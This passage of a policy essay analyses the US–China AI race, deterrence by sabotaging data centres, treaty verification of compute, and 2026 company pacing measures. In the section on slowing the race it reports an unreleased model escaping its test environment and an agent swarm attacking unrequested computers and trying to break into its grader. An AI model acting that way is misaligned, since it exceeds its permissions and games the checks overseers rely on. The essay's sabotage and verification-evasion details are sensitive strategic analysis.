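Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the argument. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, better cyber defences or more factories that use AI. A company might take the lead on a test in September and lose it in October. A lead threatens others only if it lets one side do something the other cannot prevent and lasts long enough to be used.

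Bauschard also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself, because it warns that AI may escape human control but then treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This criticism is weaker. Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems, and that China would be a military threat if it kept control. A government can reasonably worry about both possibilities.

The better objection is that talk of a race could help cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the American lead became lasting. A larger lead would not necessarily make the United States safer if it persuaded China that it had little time left to act.

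According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the U.S. and Chinese governments have so far mostly overlooked the idea of winning military dominance through superintelligence, and insofar as they are racing, it is to use AI in their economies.

### Why expected decline can cause war

War destroys lives and property, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. Another is that a government may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war for this second reason, even when neither side is mistaken about anything. A state that attacks now because it expects to be weaker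 later is fighting a preventive war.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state must divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, each suffers damage worth 0.1 and the winner keeps both prizes. If they keep the peace today, they bargain again tomorrow. The rising state then makes an offer, and the declining state either accepts it or fights over tomorrow's prize, in which case each again suffers damage worth 0.1.

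Suppose also that the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today but only 0.1 tomorrow. War today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. The most the rising state can offer for peace today is all of today's prize, worth 1. Fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state will offer it nothing then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, so it attacks today.

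| Chance of winning today | Chance of winning tomorrow | Value of war today | Best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | A bargain exists |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | A bargain exists |

The rising state would rather avoid this war. It expects only 0.5 from fighting, so it would promise the other state all of today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's, keeping 0.7 for itself. But by tomorrow it will be strong enough to break that promise, and nobody can make it keep its word. The two states therefore fight, even though both know that the war will waste a combined 0.2.

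Limiting the shift in power would remove the problem. If an agreement kept the declining state's chance tomorrow above 0.4, that state would prefer peace to war. The agreement would have to stop the rising state from gaining strength, because a promise not to use that strength later would be worthless.

The prospect of a more destructive war can also keep the peace. If the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today and a 0.1 chance later, it would rather accept its decline than fight a war that did it damage worth more than 0.4 of a prize. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. But the example has only two prizes. If the winner kept ten and the state's chance stayed at 0.1 after today, the damage would have to be worth more than six prizes to deter the attack. A government that believed an advantage would be permanent might therefore accept risks that would be absurd in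 an ordinary rivalry.

A declining state may also have a less damaging option than war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor instead of invading Iraq. If sabotage could keep the declining state's chance of winning a war at 0.7, the rising state would have to offer it 0.6 tomorrow instead of nothing, so the declining state would accept losses of up to 0.6 to carry out the sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

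In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states will use such sabotage to deter each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state that raced to superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it controlled the system and might harm everyone if it didn't, so its rivals have good reason to stop it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that presents this argument, describes methods ranging from covertly spoiling training runs to physically damaging data centres. If every state expects this response, none will try to build superintelligence alone.

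Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a prediction and partly as advice. They think it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM is attractive because deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up, as a race does.

Critics doubt that a state would detect a dangerous project in time. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or automating AI research. Supporters of MAIM reply that a frontier project employs many people and depends on large facilities, which makes it hard to hide from spies. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated every American AI company. But a spy might learn that a company was training a new model without learning what the model could do.

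It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Automation of research happens gradually, so a developer may never pass an obvious point at which a rival must act. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, because a government that isn't sure how far it can go may stop early. They suggest focusing deterrence on projects that hand AI research over to AI. This answer is only partly convincing, because a government that is less cautious may still go too far, and its rival may attack because of a misunderstanding.

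A developer might also spread its computing over many sites or protect it underground. One counterargument is that AI infrastructure is expensive, exposed and slow to replace. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. Security that keeps criminals from stealing a model could also keep rivals from sabotaging it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, a rival could stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

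The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree in advance on a ladder of responses that begins with covert action, and to build data centres far from cities. These measures would probably reduce the danger, but a country could still treat an attack on its most valuable industry as the start of a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects MAIM because it relies on threats of preventive war, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

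### What attacks on data centres would achieve

A threat to destroy AI infrastructure deters a government only if carrying it out would set the government back a long way. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* tries to estimate the size of that setback by comparing forecasts of computing power and software progress with versions in which an attacker has destroyed part of a country's chips.

Destroying existing data centres sets a country back a great deal for some months but much less after that, because new ones soon add far more computing power than was lost. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects to have 500 in a year. If an attacker destroys 90 units and the country still adds 400 over the year, it will have 410 instead of 500.

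| Target | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | Almost ten times the maximum delay, but little effect late in development |
| Both | About the same maximum delay, but effective for longer |
| Both, followed by 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

In all of these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. Attacks on chip factories work best early, when governments have the least evidence that the danger is real. By the time the evidence is strong, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

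The defender can also take computing power from other companies and customers and give it to its leading developer. In the model, handing over 90% of what survives nearly cancels the effect of attacking both data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading developer could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan intended to slow American AI might instead provoke the US government into creating a much larger single project.

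An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some of which contain many separate buildings. China would find this much harder than the United States would, because it has more targets to hit and less ability to strike overseas. China also relies on imported or smuggled Nvidia chips, so destroying the American supply chain would damage its own AI industry.

These results depend on uncertain forecasts, and the model assumes that the defender keeps spending whatever it takes to rebuild. Investors might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could bomb. Still, the model casts doubt on one part of MAIM, because a government that expects only a few years' delay might decide to absorb the attack and carry on. It would then have strong reasons to develop AI secretly and for military use. Cyberattacks would be less likely to start a war, but nobody has good estimates of how much delay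 they would cause.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that combines deterrence with a treaty. The project recommends the scenario's Plan A but gives it, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Thomas Larsen, a member of the team, said that developing superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

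Under the plan, the United States and China ban rapid intelligence explosions, publish what happens in research data centres and let companies in many countries catch up. They agree despite not trusting each other, because China is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing, while the United States wants to slow down without letting China overtake it. In terms of the bargaining example, the treaty keeps the future balance of power close to the current one.

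Each country would declare its chips, move them to monitored data centres and let the other inspect them. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips through power use and sales records. A secret effort using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That fits the project's rule that ten times the computing power makes progress five times faster. Under that rule, progress with 1.5% of the chips would be about 19 times slower.

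The treaty would allow both countries to keep building data centres, which creates a new danger. If the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with far more computing power than before. Forethought compares it to piling up dry tinder beside a fire, and calculates how long an intelligence explosion would last if it would have taken a year in 2030:

| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
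|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States might also build data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's sites without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo wants the penalty to be severe enough that no government would use it over a tariff, but less likely than an attack on home soil to start a world war.

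Forethought's best objection is that the fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear states from attacking each other, would make the treaty harder to enforce. If the United States broke it, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return. China might prefer to keep its data centres and join the race.

China would have particular reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation of the deal. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps a reserve, roughly its computing power from before the deal, that its rival cannot destroy. If both sides destroyed everything else, the United States would have 80% of what remained and China 8%, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

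Kokotajlo accepts that a government might be too afraid of the consequences to act. He replies that such a government must think the other side's project is probably safe, and that the world would still have gained several years to study the danger. This reply is weaker if the government is wrong about the project's safety, a possibility Kokotajlo considers the plan's greatest weakness. It also doesn't address the case of a government that sees the danger clearly but expects to lose even more by acting.

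Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anyone checked it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with people in charge, the owner of a deliberately vulnerable data centre may feel pressure to use it before losing it, because unlike a submarine, it cannot survive an attack and retaliate later.

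A safer deal might let software improve slowly while banning new data centres and chip factories. If the deal collapsed, the rivals would need time to build more computing power. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because governments could later allow more construction but would be very reluctant to demolish what they had built. Kokotajlo finds this alternative reasonable but points out that chips can be destroyed, while an algorithm can't be uninvented.

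According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan also has almost no procedure for deciding what to allow, even though it explains in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other. Kokotajlo expects national regulators to decide and other governments to bargain, protest or impose tariffs when they disagree. States handle many disputes like this, but it is a slow way to settle whether a new training method is about to cause an intelligence explosion.

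### Export controls and the closing window

A government can also try to keep its lead by denying rivals the means to catch up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. Chips are a good target because only a few companies can design or make the best ones, and customers cannot copy them as they can software. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped sales to most other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew those limits.

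Chinese developers still get access to some American chips by buying them legally, smuggling them or renting computers abroad. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* assumes that closing off part of this supply would reduce China's share of the world's AI computing power from 14% to 9%. That would slow China down, but China could still copy ideas and use its chips more efficiently. Commercial pressure also makes the supply harder to close off, and Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the US government to remove controls on its chips.

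Export controls on chips slow China's AI development, but they also increase the shift in power that China has reason to fear. They could also remove a restraint on war. Chinese developers use chips made in Taiwan, so China would lose something if a conflict destroyed the factories there. If the controls worked perfectly, it would lose much less. This is an inference about one motive among many, and China would still have strong reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan.

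Smuggling also makes a future agreement harder, because a government cannot prove it is obeying limits if it doesn't know where its country's chips are. Kokotajlo would therefore have the United States either enforce its controls properly or repeal them.

China has begun to restrict its own exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China published a draft that adds 40 technologies to its control list, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. The list has 23 entries on AI, including core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents used in defence. It also covers the design of AI chips with stacked or closely packed parts.

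The American controls mainly deny hardware to a country that is behind, while the Chinese draft mainly restricts the export of technical knowledge. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes transferring a technology from giving customers access to a service. Foreigners could therefore probably keep using many Chinese models online, and the draft is unlikely to slow the leading American developers much.

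Exporters had to register some transfers in advance from the day China published its draft export controls, although the ministries were taking comments until 15 November. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. But in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade specialist Wendy Cutler warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions, only weeks after the two governments had agreed to start talks on AI.

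## Have companies or governments managed to slow the race?

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their work to make it safer. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But no US law, and no agreement between companies or countries, limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

### From a voluntary test to a pause in training

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that partly restored this oversight by letting the government review the most capable models before release, but only if the developer agrees. By early August, officials had turned this into a framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that allows testing up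 to 30 days before public release.

A month of testing may reveal that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but the testing does little to slow the race, because the developer can meanwhile use the finished model internally, even to help build the next one.

OpenAI proposed a federal law in the same week. The company wanted Congress to turn recent and pending state laws into national rules (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had their own bipartisan draft. At the end of November, politicians and companies were still arguing about what such a law should contain.

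The later debate took its name from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July by employees of frontier companies. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

OpenAI gave two reasons for concern in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. The other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei later said that in this incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. The attack did little economic damage.

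OpenAI's pause is better evidence of restraint than any letter, because it delayed the company's work. But the delay cannot have been very long, since OpenAI had finished both Astra and a stronger successor by November.

### Amodei's September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face incident also worried him because he thought within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

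Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that period could not deceive people or carry out attacks coherently, so researchers could not have used the extra time to learn much about controlling later systems. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and that even one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the danger.

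His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
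- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators and has since begun working with them. The evaluators do not slow development themselves, but they were a sensible place to start, because rivals have no reason to trust a promise to slow down if nobody outside the company can check it.

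Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, disagreed. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged the shift towards safety would have a cost.

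A chief executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown that would apply to every rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both prefer a slower pace and still race because each expects the other to race. The endorsements suggest that several leaders would prefer a joint slowdown, but not that any of them would slow down first.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they agreed each frontier developer should have:

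1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks and whether it breaks into systems by itself.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

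The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the government was considering doing so. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

A company could pass every audit and still develop AI twice as fast as before, because the auditors would check its controls rather than its speed. In Gan's model, such audits make a catastrophe less likely but also make companies race slightly faster.

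The board committee could still matter. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Under the accord, the people who check a company's controls should also report to directors who don't run the company. That might have brought such warnings to people who could act on them, though directors can also ignore warnings.

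Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". They disagree largely about what went wrong in 2026. Better controls might be enough if companies were merely careless with their tests, but checking the existing controls will not be enough if models are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them.

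### Five principles and a 14-day wait

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlines a possible US law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
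- **Testing and auditing.** Government or licensed private testers examine each model, with the power to block its training or release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do.
- **A speed limit.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A company can't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability until its safety and security have improved to match.

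The newest idea, the speed limit, would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their successors, one after another, without people understanding what is happening. He does not want to ban companies from using AI for routine parts of their research, as they already do, such as writing code that filters data.

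Anthropic also took several steps without waiting for a law. Amodei describes them as experiments, so the company could reverse them:

- It won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. It can use the model for safety and security work in that time.
- It put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect the parameters from theft and to improve alignment.
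- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

The delay to pre-training is the largest sacrifice among these that has been quantified. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would use up about half its lead. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's price is weak evidence of how they viewed the delay.

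The 14-day wait is far less impressive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, so six 14-day waits would gain the world 84 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

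Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström's arithmetic is still a fair test of the plan. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, so a legal speed limit might provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, while Anthropic's own version would add far less.

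### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has focused more on what a company must demonstrate than on how long it should wait. In September Altman said older safety policies had mainly covered the release of finished models and neglected what happens during development. *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to "significantly increase capability".

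A safety case written before training can stop a dangerous model from being built, which a test before release cannot do. But the company has to predict what the model will be able to do, and it is assessing its own project. The safety case would be much more convincing if an outside reviewer could reject it.

Agreeing on a common rule has been harder. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* (2026) predicted that the company would have difficulty getting every frontier developer to agree on one of them.

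On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards.

OpenAI wants the first check to be whether people can monitor a model well enough. It proposes measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores to encourage a common scale. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Until OpenAI sets that threshold, the check can't slow any developer down.

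### What binds anyone?

Some laws bind frontier companies, but they mainly require the companies to manage and report risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act has similar requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, but neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI.

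| Measure | Who must comply | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, by law | None directly |
| Review under the June order | Nobody, since developers can decline | May delay a public release, but not internal work |
| OpenAI's pause in August | OpenAI, by its own choice | Some delay |
| White House Accord | Nobody, by law | None |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | Anthropic, by its own choice | At least six weeks |
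| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic, as an experiment | At most 14 days per leading model |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Nobody unless Congress passes it | 60 to 90 days per leading model |

The US government can act forcefully, but its June order on Fable 5 restricted who could use a finished model and did not limit development of the next one.

There is little sign that the frontier as a whole has slowed. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may still have been sincere, because the company might have gone even faster without restraint. But the finding does show that a company can hold back in some ways and accelerate overall, especially when its models do more of the research.

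Anthropic announced its largest delay just as the delay was beginning. Whether it slows the race depends on what the other companies do by January. If they catch up and keep racing, the delay will have reduced Anthropic's lead and given the world very little extra time.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Anthropic's critics suspect that its proposals would help it keep its position. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture means an industry, or one company in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit.

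Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection from the opposite political direction. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that each part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The company would be asking the government to make its rivals adopt testing practices that it had already adopted itself. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm.

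Sacks's objection is weaker against the November proposals, since they would exempt companies that are well behind the frontier. A waiting period would also slow the leader most. If one company finishes a much stronger model three months before its rival but has to wait 90 days before using that model for research, the rival can nearly catch up. A permanent cap on ability, by contrast, could stop a new company from ever overtaking the established ones.

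Karpf's argument about embedded evaluators is stronger. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the bank and the government can fine it. An evaluator whom a company invites in can't force it to do anything. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that may end up applying for a job at the company they are supposed to check, but matching the salary may make them dependent on the company's money.

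Amodei's November proposals address part of this objection by giving testers legal power to block training, but they would not by themselves solve the problem of pay or of evaluators changing sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also points to two of Amodei's positions that fit badly with a simple attempt at regulatory capture. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want following the rules to shield companies from liability for harm. An established company that mainly wanted protection would have more reason to ask for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits.

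### May competitors agree to slow down?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If the leading AI companies agreed not to release better products until a set date, customers would have to wait for improvements and the companies would avoid the expense of competing. Such an agreement could be illegal in the United States even if the companies cared only about safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work.

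Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin.

Each company can write safety cases, invite evaluators or delay its own training without an agreement with anyone. Companies can probably also develop common ways to test models, as long as each one remains free to decide what to sell and when. A joint promise to slow down carries a much greater legal risk. But according to the theory of racing, companies need such a promise, because one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on.

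A law that limited every frontier company would largely avoid the conflict with competition law, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. It would also be harder to abandon than a private agreement. The competition-law objection is therefore a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it does little to justify having none.

### How long would the lead last?

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by about as much as they lead China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His proposed speed limit could use up that lead, because six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. If researchers could do half their usual work during each wait, the real delay would be 6 to 9 months, which would fit within a one-year lead but not a six-month one.

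The calculation assumes that China's progress would not slow as well, but Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips at the same time, to make the lead last longer. However, a larger lead could tempt China to sabotage American projects.

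The objection is strongest against a long slowdown by the United States alone. It is weak against the steps taken so far, because a six-week delay is small even compared with a six-month lead. A slowdown much longer than a year would need China's cooperation.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have talked about AI risks several times but have put very little in writing. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not say how much an AI system could influence the person making the decision.

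In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address* (Curi, 2026). After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the US government announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei welcomed.

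Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports in her column on China's AI industry that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

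| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written account by the White House |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Written announcement by the White House |
| November 2026 | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Remark by Trump |
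| November 2026 | Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI | Remark by Bessent |

If Bessent described the talks correctly, the Shenzhen agreement would be much broader than the one from Lima because it would also cover conventional war. But officials can easily deny or reinterpret an agreement that only the other side has reported. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing every target to approving a list of a thousand targets with one click.

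These statements cover how armed forces use AI and what governments tell each other when something goes wrong, but none of them limits AI development.

Chinese officials and state publications have become more open about extreme risks. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

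These warnings count against the common assumption that Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that China would accept limits. A country that is behind in a race gains if everyone slows down, so it has a self-interested reason to warn of danger. A better test would be whether China let foreigners inspect its data centres.

### What a verified limit would have to check

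If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train any AI model, each would need to know where the other's chips were, whether the other had undeclared data centres, and what the chips in the declared ones were doing.

Chips are the easiest to count, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could compare factory records with sales records and with the serial numbers in each data centre. A chip could also help prove its location by answering coded messages from a server in a known place. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody has moved the chip's secret code to another device.

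Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the construction, the power lines and the heat. Smaller sites are harder to detect, since 1,000 chips would use only 1.5 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. A government might spread a secret project over many such sites, though this would slow training and make the project harder to keep secret.

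Training runs are the hardest to check, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, train a permitted model or train a forbidden one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on, and that their owner keep a full account of the model's training. Inspectors could then pick chips at random, repeat small parts of the declared training and check whether the results matched the saved records.

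Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret project used 1% of the declared chips and inspectors checked the records of 300 chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the project. If it used only 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%. These figures assume that the records are genuine and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden run in them. Random checks would also miss chips that a government never declared, so all three kinds of inspection are needed together.

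An inspector who examines a training run might steal the model or learn how to build it. Cryptography can reduce this risk. A developer could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its records, which reveals nothing about their contents but makes later changes detectable. Inspectors could then ask to see only a few randomly chosen parts, on a computer that both sides had checked. Governments have not yet relied on such methods to enforce a limit on a rival's AI, and a state would want to know that the rival's best hackers couldn't defeat these methods.

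A limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If better software made training three times as efficient every year, then after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took nine times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

Amodei's speed limit would be still harder to verify between countries. Inspectors would have to find out which model was helping with which research, and a company could pass a new model's ideas to its staff without leaving much of a trace. Evaluators working inside the company might notice, but the United States is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic, and China is just as unlikely to let Americans into DeepSeek. A cap on chips or large training runs is therefore more realistic for a treaty, while a waiting period is better suited to national law.

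### What governments could do without inspection

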